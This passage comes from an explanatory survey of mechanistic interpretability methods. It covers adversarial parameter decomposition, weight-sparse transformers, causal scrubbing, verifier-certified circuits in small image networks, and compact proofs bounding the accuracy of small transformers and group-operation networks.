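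This requirement also offers a way to extend explanations from single prompts to larger sets. If one group of pieces is enough for prompt A and another is enough for prompt B, the two groups together should be enough for both, since the pieces added to each group can be present or absent without affecting the answer to its prompt. Attribution graphs lack this property. In principle, Bushnaq and colleagues could keep merging explanations until they had one for the whole model.

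The decomposition has about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 matter at each position. Allowing more pieces left the number in use roughly constant, whereas transcoders used almost all the capacity they were given. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes for a definite list of pieces. The decomposition also covers attention, because the strength with which one position attends to another is a sum of contributions from pairs of pieces. In the second layer, one pair accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens across several heads, and removing its contribution destroys that attention.

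Performance is less impressive. Running on only the pieces marked as important, the model does about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. With random partial removal of the rest, the figure is 27%. (The 10% figure for Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary came from replacing only one layer of a far larger model.)

The adversarial tests went worse. Bushnaq and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the altered model's predictions were from the original's. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 40.2 after 320 steps, by which point the altered model gave almost no probability to tokens that the original expected. Pieces marked as unimportant can therefore change the output drastically.

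They don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from many unused pieces. But they can't satisfactorily say how much robustness is enough, and they are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for merging explanations.

One of the paper's examples shows how misleading a neat circuit can be. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. In a weak test that removes all the other pieces at once, keeping just six pieces raised this to 0.895. The roles of the six were also easy to interpret. Some carried information about femaleness forward from "princess", and the others detected the verb and predicted a pronoun. The six also gave the right answer for "The lady lost". But when an adversary chose which of the remaining pieces to leave in, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

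Under the stricter test, the circuit had 150 pieces and the probability under attack was 0.443. The six-piece version omitted the parts that suppress other answers, which matter most for a safety claim. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much of the existing work on finding circuits has the same flaw. They did not try to understand all 150 pieces. Their graphs also record only how strongly one piece affected another on that prompt, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

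### Training models that are easier to trace

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are small to begin with. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron had only a few connections. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything outside the circuit held at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same overall loss.

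One task is to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the text. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of them, and the other 32 could matter on other inputs.

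A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. When they tried longer lists, the complete model made the expected mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Understanding the circuit helped them find a failure that ordinary tests could easily have missed, but finding one failure is much easier than showing that there are no others.

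Gao, Rajaram and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as a dense model of similar ability. The researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

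"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" suggests using a sparse model to explain a dense one. In early experiments, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark opened the text and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. They propose building such a sparse model for a narrow range of inputs, such as those involving deception. A guarantee about the dense model would also need a bound on the translation error.

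Small circuits for chosen tasks don't show what a weight does outside those tasks. To study this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it only elsewhere recovered no more than 25%, and the rule also held up on new text.

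In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from the MLP layers had a reliable rule for when they matter. The share was 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the weights it leaves non-zero still lack a short description. The rules also don't describe what a weight contributes when it matters.

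The shares in the table below measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The results for large models are for single prompts or simple arithmetic, and the attempts to cover all inputs use models that are tiny by current standards.

| Method | Largest model | One prompt or all inputs | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One prompt | A satisfying account for about a quarter of prompts tried |
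| Virtual weights between features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | All 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 | Most direct connections between the features active on them |
| Attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition | Mostly toy models | All inputs, in principle | Known mechanisms in toy models |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | 67 million parameters, four layers | Pieces for all inputs, circuits for one prompt | Performance equal to 8–27% of the original's training |
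| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | One simple task at a time | Small circuits on 20 tasks, three of them interpreted by hand |
| Rules for single weights | OpenAI's weight-sparse model | A sample of text like the training data | 15% of non-zero MLP weights sampled |

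## Certifying that a circuit matches the model

To check that a proposed circuit does what the model does, researchers usually disable the rest of the network and see whether the output changes. They can disable a part in several ways, and the result can depend on which they use. Zero ablation sets the part's activations to zero. Mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did with their quotation-mark circuit. Resampling ablation replaces them with the activations from another input, chosen at random.

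*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling. Researchers who call a part unimportant usually mean that its signal carries no information relevant to the task, not that later layers could do without the signal. Suppose a part outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next layer squares the value and relies on the result being 1. The sign makes no difference. Zero ablation changes the square to 0, and so does mean ablation, because the average of +1 and −1 is 0. Both tests wrongly suggest that the part's information matters. Resampling supplies another +1 or −1, so the square is still 1.

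### Testing what the parts do

These tests show which parts matter but not what they do. Redwood's causal scrubbing method tests both. Suppose an input contains three numbers, and a researcher believes that part A of the network records whether the first number is above 3 and part B whether the second is. The researcher also believes that a later part, D, records whether at least one of them is, and that the third number is irrelevant. If this is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. Causal scrubbing works back from the output and makes random replacements of every kind the hypothesis allows in a single run. If performance drops, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

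Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The team measured performance on a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. One version of the explanation recovered 88%, and a more detailed version recovered 72%. The team also studied induction heads in a two-layer language model. These are attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. A simple explanation of them recovered 35%, and a revised one recovered 86%.

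It is unclear how good these scores are. One author later commented that they regretted assuming the scores were easy to interpret. In another comment, co-author Buck Shlegeris said that the results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability, and he doubted that anyone has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size.

Even a score of 100% would not prove a hypothesis. Like a feature dictionary, the test can't separate two features that always occur together in the dataset. A hypothesis can also score well because it ignores a correlation. Suppose two noise terms are each +1 or −1 and always equal. Their sum is +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If the test resamples the terms independently, the variance falls to 2, and the altered model may perform better because it has less noise. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis,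 choosing whichever detail changes the score most. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial test, which their six-piece circuit for "The princess lost" failed, has a similar purpose.

### What a sample leaves open

Suppose a network takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs

x + 100 · ReLU(x − 0.95)

If every sampled input is below 0.95, the ReLU term is zero on all of them, so a circuit without it scores perfectly under zero, mean and resampling ablation. Yet at x = 1, the network outputs 6 and the circuit outputs 1. These tests could miss a mechanism that responds only to a rare phrase for the same reason.

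Agreement on fresh samples can therefore support a claim of form (c) but not one of form (a).

The circuit itself may also depend on which examples the researcher picked. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and describes this as a core limitation of circuit discovery. It cites an experiment on a method for transformers in which just paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits.

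### From samples to proofs

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the sample with a neural network verifier. This program takes a network, a condition on the input and a forbidden condition on the output, and tries to determine whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. If it proves that none does, the network avoids the forbidden output for every input that meets the input condition, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

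Verifiers calculate bounds on the difference between the circuit's output and the model's. These bounds can be loose. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but if x is between −1 and 1, a verifier that bounds each term separately finds that each is between 0 and 1, and so concludes only that the difference is between −1 and 1. Splitting the problem by the sign of x gives the exact answer, because both terms are 0 when x is negative and both equal x when it is positive. But every neuron that could be on or off within the input region may double the number of cases. Verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on all of them, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Verifiers therefore sometimes run out of time before they reach an answer.

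Let f_G(z) be the network's output on input z. Let f_C(z | α) be the output of circuit C on z when the activations outside the circuit have the values α. Let Z contain every input within a distance ε of at least one of a few chosen inputs. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit *input-robust* if, for fixed α,

|f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

They call it *patching-robust* if, for each chosen input x,

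|f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α that the network produces on some input in Z

Input-robustness varies the input and keeps the replacement activations constant, while patching-robustness does the reverse.

A verifier normally checks one network, but these conditions compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore stack a copy of the circuit alongside the full network and treat the pair as a single network. For input-robustness, both receive the same input z, and the verifier checks that their outputs never differ by more than δ. For patching-robustness, the full network receives z while the circuit receives x, and the full network supplies the activations for components outside the circuit. With a third copy, one query can certify both properties.

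### Four meanings of "minimal"

The whole network always matches itself, so a match is informative only if the circuit leaves something out. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards for how small a circuit is, using a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The network has six parts:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
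- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Its output is the XOR of all six. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also gives x₂ on all four inputs when every part outside the circuit outputs 0.

A circuit is **quasi-minimal** if it is faithful and contains at least one part whose removal would make it unfaithful. The circuit {v₁, v₆} qualifies because removing v₁ would make it unfaithful, even though v₆ is unnecessary.

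A circuit is **locally minimal** if removing any single part would make it unfaithful. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal. Without v₂, for instance, it outputs x₂ ⊕ x₁. But removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which is still faithful.

A circuit is **subset-minimal** if no smaller selection of its parts is faithful. The circuit {v₂, v₄} gives x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither part can compute x₂ alone.

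It is **cardinally minimal** if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer parts. Here that circuit is {v₁}.

The circuit made up of the first five parts is locally minimal, although Hadad and colleagues present it as quasi-minimal and meeting no stricter standard. Removing v₁ makes the output 0, and removing any of the other four parts leaves its counterpart uncancelled.

The usual way to find a circuit is to start with the whole network, try removing each part in turn, and keep every removal that preserves the match. In this example, the procedure can remove only v₆, whatever order it tries the parts in, so it ends with five parts even though one would be enough to preserve the match.

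*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) gives a faster method. It puts the network's parts in order and tests whether the circuit left after removing the first k parts still matches the model. The circuit matches when no parts are removed and fails to match when all of them are, so there must be a point where removing one more part breaks the match. A binary search finds such a point in about 25 tests for a network with 30 million parts. The resulting circuit is only guaranteed to be quasi-minimal, so it could still contain almost the whole network.

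Adding v₂ to the faithful circuit {v₁} breaks it, so trying to remove each part once is not guaranteed to produce a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding parts never breaks a faithful circuit, and so one pass is enough, when the test requires both input- and patching-robustness and two conditions hold. The region that supplies the replacement activations must include the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs must be one the network could produce on a single input.

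The condition about mixtures is demanding. In the example, v₂ and v₃ are always equal, so the network can never produce v₂ = 0 with v₃ = 1. If the test allowed such mixtures, {v₁} would fail it, because v₂ and v₃ might no longer cancel. The smallest faithful circuit would then be {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}.

### Certified circuits in image networks

Hadad and colleagues tried their method on four small image networks, using a leading verifier, α-β-CROWN. Three of the networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth helps steer a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The largest has about 273,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. The circuits' parts are neurons in the digit network and filters, which scan the image for small patterns, in the other three.

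They took at least 100 sets of three images for each network and searched for a circuit in two ways. One search tested each removal on the three images. The other used the verifier to check each removal for every image within ε of them, where ε is the most that any one pixel value may change. The table shows the results for input-robustness.

| Network | Total parts | ε | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average parts kept: sampled / certified | Average time per certified circuit |
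|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.010 | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits were robust by construction. The sampled search took less than a third of a second on average, but most of its circuits failed somewhere within the region, even though the changes to the image were almost invisible. A tougher sampling test might have narrowed the gap, since this one used only three unaltered images.

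The sampled circuits mostly left out parts that the certified ones needed. For MNIST with ε = 0.05, the certified circuits contained an average of 16 neurons that the sampled ones lacked. Almost all the neurons in the sampled circuits were also in the certified ones.

Patching-robustness took more computation to certify. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed, depending on the network. A certified CIFAR-10 circuit took about 90 minutes and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average, so it hardly simplified the network. The verifier also timed out on 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from the percentages.

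They then looked for the smallest possible circuits on 50 images of digits. Their method searches for blocking sets, which are groups of parts such that every faithful circuit must include at least one part from each group. If {a, b} and {b, c} are both blocking sets, a faithful circuit needs a or b, and also b or c. Part b meets both requirements, so these two sets show only that the circuit needs at least one part. This lower bound can rise as the search finds more blocking sets.

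Some circuits found by removing parts one at a time had exactly as many parts as the lower bound, so they could not have been smaller. The bound, too, assumes that adding parts never breaks a faithful circuit. The search needed thousands of verifier queries per image, even with blocking sets limited to three parts. The number of groups of one to three parts grows from 6,579 for 34 neurons to about 4.5 × 10²¹ for 30 million features.

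### What the certificate covers

An input-robustness certificate covers only images very close to the chosen ones. Extending it makes the explanation less useful, because the circuit grows to nearly the whole network long before the region includes most images. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε from 0.005 to 0.05 for MNIST, the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For TaxiNet, an ε of only 0.01 brought the average to 7.9 of the 8 filters.

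Patching-robustness has a different weakness. The replacement activations come from near-copies of the same image and still carry almost all the information about it. If ε were 0, they would be identical to the originals, and a circuit with no parts would pass. In one run that required both kinds of robustness, the search removed every part, and Hadad and colleagues excluded that run from their results. Resampling from unrelated inputs, as in causal scrubbing, is a much harder test, but researchers have applied it only to samples.

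What a certificate guarantees also depends on how a match is defined. The main experiments on the three classifiers compared only the score of the correct class, so a certified circuit can match the network on that score and still choose a different class. The input-robustness tests allowed the score to differ by up to 2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 5 for GTSRB. If these scores were a language model's logits, a difference of 2 would multiply the odds of one token against another by e² ≈ 7.4, and a difference of 5 by about 148. In a further MNIST test that required all ten scores to stay within 4 of the network's, the average certified circuit had 28.1 of the 34 neurons.

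Faster computers alone would not make this work for language models. Verifiers can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major remaining challenges. It is also unclear which region of inputs to certify. Slightly changing every pixel of an image gives another image, but slightly changing a token's vector usually gives one that corresponds to no token. Two prompts with the same meaning may also have vectors that are far apart.

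A faithful circuit will tend to reproduce any harmful answer the model gives in the region, so even a perfect match doesn't make the model safe. The certificate becomes useful for safety when someone also proves that the circuit behaves safely. For example, suppose the certificate guarantees that the circuit's and the model's scores differ by at most δ throughout the region. If the circuit's score for a forbidden output is always at least δ below some threshold, the model's score can't exceed that threshold anywhere in the region.

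However, the stacked query contains the entire model, so a verifier that can answer it could probably check the model for the forbidden output directly. A certified circuit is more useful for questions that nobody can write as a condition on the output, such as whether a false statement was deliberate. A person might be able to answer such a question by studying the circuit, if it is small enough to understand.

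### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A network with 34 parts has 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, possible circuits, and one with 72 parts has about 4.7 × 10²¹. A search doesn't have to try them all, but even clever searches have limits. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) report proofs that understanding cognitive systems through their circuits would remain computationally hard even without many of the practical obstacles. They also report that the task is provably inapproximable, which generally means that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee an answer within a given margin of the best one.

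Worst-case results like these show that any efficient method would fail on some networks, but not that trained networks are among them. Finding the smallest set that satisfies a list of blocking sets is also NP-complete, yet Hadad and colleagues note that modern solvers can often do it in practice.

Any certified circuit that people can understand is also enough for a guarantee, however they found it and even if a smaller one exists. But they can't avoid the difficulty of certifying it, and if the verifier times out, there is no guarantee.

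### When several explanations fit

Of the 64 possible circuits in the XOR network, 16 are faithful, and five of those are subset-minimal. These five imply incompatible explanations of how the network works. Under {v₁}, the network copies x₂, while under {v₂, v₄} it combines x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂. Both circuits are correct on every possible input, so more testing cannot rule out either one.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls certifying that a circuit matches the model perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery, because different methods of analysis can produce different circuits for the same language model behaviour. Tests that intervene on a network's internal states don't fully solve the problem, because more than one algorithm can get a perfect score on them, and a single algorithm can match several different subspaces of the network's activations equally well.

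This does not undermine a claim of form (a). If a circuit matches the model to within δ on every input in X, and the circuit's outputs are acceptable with a margin of δ, then the model's outputs are acceptable too. Another circuit may also match the model to within δ, in which case the two circuits' outputs differ by at most 2δ on those inputs. The original proof still holds, regardless of which circuit describes what the network "really" does.

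The choice of circuit matters a great deal for a claim of form (d). Suppose x₁ records whether the user is unaware of a failed test. A developer could present {v₁} as evidence that the user's ignorance does not affect the answer, and a critic could present {v₂, v₄} as equally good evidence that it does. The claim therefore has to be about the whole network rather than one circuit chosen from several.

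Patching-robustness can test this directly. Let the "circuit" be everything except the suspect mechanism K, and let K's activations take every value they could have on inputs in the region. If the output never changes by more than δ, K has almost no influence there. In the XOR network, v₂ fails this test because flipping it flips the output. But if K consists of both v₂ and v₃, and both take their values from the same alternative input, their effects cancel and K passes. The developer therefore has to specify whether a mechanism with no influence as a whole may contain parts that each affect the output.

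## Turning an explanation into a proof

Hadad and colleagues' certificates cover only inputs close to a few chosen ones. Gross and colleagues wanted theorems about every input a network can receive. They hoped an explanation of the network would make such theorems practical to prove, and tested this on their transformers that output the largest of four numbers. A compact proof establishes a formal bound on a model's behaviour with far less computation than trying every input.

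### A program and an argument

All their theorems are claims of form (b), written as

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

Here M is the network, t is an input, l is the correct answer, f is a scoring rule, and E is the average over a distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues score a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, and treat all sequences as equally likely, so b is a lower bound on accuracy.

A proof has two components, C and Q. C is a computer program that takes a network's weights and outputs a number. Q is a mathematical argument that this number doesn't exceed the network's true average score, whatever the weights are. The researchers write Q once. To get a theorem about a particular network, they run C on its weights. The proof is Q together with the record of that run. Since Q has to hold for all weights, it can't assume the explanation is correct. If the explanation doesn't fit a network, C outputs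 a low number, but the theorem is still true.

The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations C performs. If C outputs 0 without reading the weights, the bound is valid but useless. C could instead run the network on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most operations. An explanation helps if it lets C get a bound b close to the true accuracy with far fewer operations.

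Where the explanation leaves out part of the network, C must replace that part's value with the most damaging one it could take. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, while other kinds of ablation use a neutral or typical value. If the network would still choose the right answer with the most damaging value, the part's actual value can't make it wrong.

Even the finished proofs have one gap, because Q concerns exact real numbers and computers round them. Gross and colleagues think existing methods could bound the rounding error, but leave this to future work.

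### What the transformers learned

Each transformer has about 8,300 weights, with one attention head, no MLP layers, and 32 numbers in the residual stream at each position. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starts, on fewer than 2.5% of the possible sequences. The models' average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92%.

The attention and copying tables largely determine the output, and a third table describes a direct path from the last number in the sequence to the output. When the model has no MLP layers, multiplying out its weight matrices gives all three tables.

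The attention table has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head could attend to. If the head simply attended more to larger numbers, every row would be the same and would rise steadily from left to right. Singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table into simple patterns and gives the strength of each, shows that this is nearly true. The strongest pattern, with a strength of about 7,800, increases with the size of the number attended to and barely depends on the last number. The next strongest pattern has a strength of about 13.

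In the copying table, every number except the smallest six or seven gives its largest boost to itself. These exceptions hardly matter, because the largest of four random numbers is that small in only about one sequence in 7,000. The order of the numbers also makes little difference. Removing the effect of position on attention changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### Fewer operations, weaker bounds

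Running a transformer on all 16.8 million sequences takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. Gross and colleagues devised 101 strategies that take fewer operations. The most accurate is the cubic proof, so named because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

The cubic proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average. Take the sequence 10, 30, 50, 20. The head should copy 50, but attention to the other numbers could distort its output. A mixture of 10s and 30s can't distort it more than the worse of the two would alone. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences that have the same largest number, the same last number, and at most one other number repeated in the remaining places. If the transformer is right on every such sequence built from the original four numbers, it must be right on the original. The proof also assumes that the numbers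 before the last one come in the worst order.

The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. It also works on longer sequences. For transformers that output the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

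But for a vocabulary of 50,000, the cube is 125 trillion. The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by using more of the explanation. Since each step down in size cuts attention by a factor of about 3.4, a number five below the largest gets less than 1/400 as much attention. C can then assume the most harmful small number instead of checking each one.

This doesn't work for numbers close to the largest, so C counts sequences that contain them as wrong. If every other number had to be either equal to the largest or at least two below it, C would count about 6% of all sequences as wrong. If the required gap were five, that would rise to 23%. In the actual proofs, the gap varies from case to case. The best sub-cubic proof in the table takes about 2²¹ operations, or 2 million, and guarantees only 70.2% accuracy.

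| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Attention never multiplied out | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
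| Attention and direct path never multiplied out | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

The proofs in the last two rows take about as many operations as the other sub-cubic proofs at this model size, but the number of operations in parts of them would grow more slowly as the model got larger.

### Keeping track of shared causes

Assuming the worst case for each part of a network separately can combine values that no single input produces. Suppose the margin by which a network favours the right answer is f(y) + g(y, z), where y and z describe the input. Let f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 10, and let g(0, z) be 9 or 11 and g(1, z) be −1 or 1, depending on z. Adding the lowest value of f to the lowest value of g gives −1, but those values require different y, and the actual margin is never below 9.

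The minimum of f is 0 and the minimum of g is −1, so adding them gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin. A negative margin would mean a wrong answer, and this bound doesn't rule one out. But f is 0 only when y = 0, and g is −1 only when y = 1, so no input can reach the bound.

The mean+diff trick fixes this by splitting g into its average over z and the difference from that average. The average is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, and the difference is 1 or −1. Adding the average to f gives 0 + 10 = 10 when y = 0 and 10 + 0 = 10 when y = 1, so the minimum of this sum is 10. The smallest possible difference is −1, so the new bound is 10 − 1 = 9, which is the true minimum.

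In the example, one could try every combination of y and z. The trick matters when f also depends on a third variable, x, and trying every combination of all three would take too much computation, because the trick handles only two variables at a time. The bound is valid whatever the functions are, but it is only tight if g changes little with z. The explanation helps by identifying which quantities barely change. The trick raised the sub-cubic proof's bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with almost no extra computation.

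### Measuring what an explanation leaves out

Gross and colleagues also measure a proof's unexplained dimensionality, which is the count of numbers it has to look up because the explanation doesn't predict them. A brute-force proof uses no explanation, so it has to look up 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The cubic proof uses three 64-by-64 tables and two small ones for position, which have 12,800 entries in total, or about 2¹⁴.

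Across all the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer unexplained dimensions, but they also gave looser bounds. A shorter description usually loses some information about the network, which can loosen the bound even when the understanding behind it is better. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same kind, the bounds were generally tighter for transformers that fitted the explanation more closely.

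They could not shorten the check of the copying table. The table copies 64 possible numbers through a space of only 32 dimensions, and they had no explanation of how. They could multiply out the table and see that copying works, but any method that took less computation would have required an explanation of why the numbers don't get mixed up. This is close to the problem of superposition, and it appears even in a network with 8,300 weights.

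The measure is attractive for interpretability in general because a researcher can't improve the score just by telling a more plausible story. The explanation has to save work in a valid proof. However, Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the transformers.

### Errors that multiply

The attention table is close to a single pattern. It is a product of four matrices, so Gross and colleagues tried to save work by simplifying each matrix separately and bounding the errors. The resulting bound on the table's error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless.

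This happens because the bound ignores how errors cancel, as it does when a verifier bounds the two terms of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) separately. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a sum of terms that each have an error. If 32 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about √32 ≈ 5.7, but the worst case is 32, which is too pessimistic by a factor of about 5.7. After three such multiplications, the factor is about 180. For matrices 4,096 wide, the factor is 64 per multiplication and would be about 10¹⁸ after ten. These figures assume that errors behave like random noise, but they show why a bound can become useless even if every approximation is good.

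Bounding the error more carefully can strengthen the guarantee. When Gross and colleagues simplified the direct path using SVD alone, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of 0.0003%. A more careful bound on the same kind of simplification gave 63.3%. They could also multiply the matrices and measure the combined error. This isn't possible in a deep network with non-linear steps between the matrices, because the matrices no longer combine into one table.

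They call this problem compounding structureless noise, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability tools would not solve the problem, because an analyst who understood every useful mechanism would still need a lot of computation to check that everything else roughly cancels.

### A different task and two rival explanations

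In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. There are 14,400 possible pairs.

Earlier researchers had explained such networks in two ways, which *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes as mutually inconsistent. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed. Rotating a tetrahedron rearranges its four corners. Similarly, each reordering of five objects rearranges five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, and many of the network's neurons correspond to pairs of such points.

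In effect, each of these neurons lowers the score of any answer that would line up its two points. The right answer lines up each point with itself, but the ReLU makes the neurons for those pairs output zero, so the right answer avoids the largest penalties. The score depends only on how a candidate answer differs from the right one, not on which two rearrangements the network received. If a network worked exactly like this, a single run would therefore show whether it gets all 14,400 cases right.

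Real networks only approximate the behaviour the explanation describes, so the proof also has to bound the difference. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates the margin by which that network favours the right answer. It counts the real network's answer as correct only if this margin is larger than any shift the real network's deviations could cause.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, and the program proved lower bounds on their accuracy that averaged only 50.4%. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 55 fitted the explanation, with an average bound of 91.7%. Many of the others departed from it in identifiable ways, for instance by lacking neurons for some of the pairs.

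Zero bounds therefore revealed networks that the researchers didn't understand, even though brute force showed these networks to be just as accurate as the others. One earlier explanation relies on sets of inputs called cosets, and interventions on the network's activations had seemed to support it. Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated these interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, so the experiment did not reveal the mismatch. When they turned the coset explanation into a proof, it gave a bound of 0% for every network.

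A bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a program may assume the worst case more often than necessary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened with the coset explanation, which does describe real features of the networks.

The program was also only about three times as fast as brute force, averaging 0.75 seconds compared with 2.20, although its advantage should grow with the number of possible inputs.

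### Opening up an MLP layer

The computation in a language model's MLP layers is harder to shorten than the computation in its attention layers. Several matrices can be multiplied into one of the same size, but not if there is a ReLU between them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons and constant attention. The model adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and subtracts 59 if the sum is 59 or more, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

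Researchers already knew that such networks represent each number as angles on a circle, but they had treated the MLP layer as a black box and described its behaviour by trying every input. Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron has its own angle φ, and that these angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' outputs then resembles a standard way of estimating the area under a curve, which is to divide it into thin rectangles. The area in question is

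∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π, a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

To bound the error, the researchers use the fact that the slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2. If a rectangle matches the curve at one point, the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from that point. Adding up these limits takes one step per neuron and covers every a, b and c at once. (This applies to the part of the ReLU that behaves like an absolute value. The rest is linear and easier to handle.)

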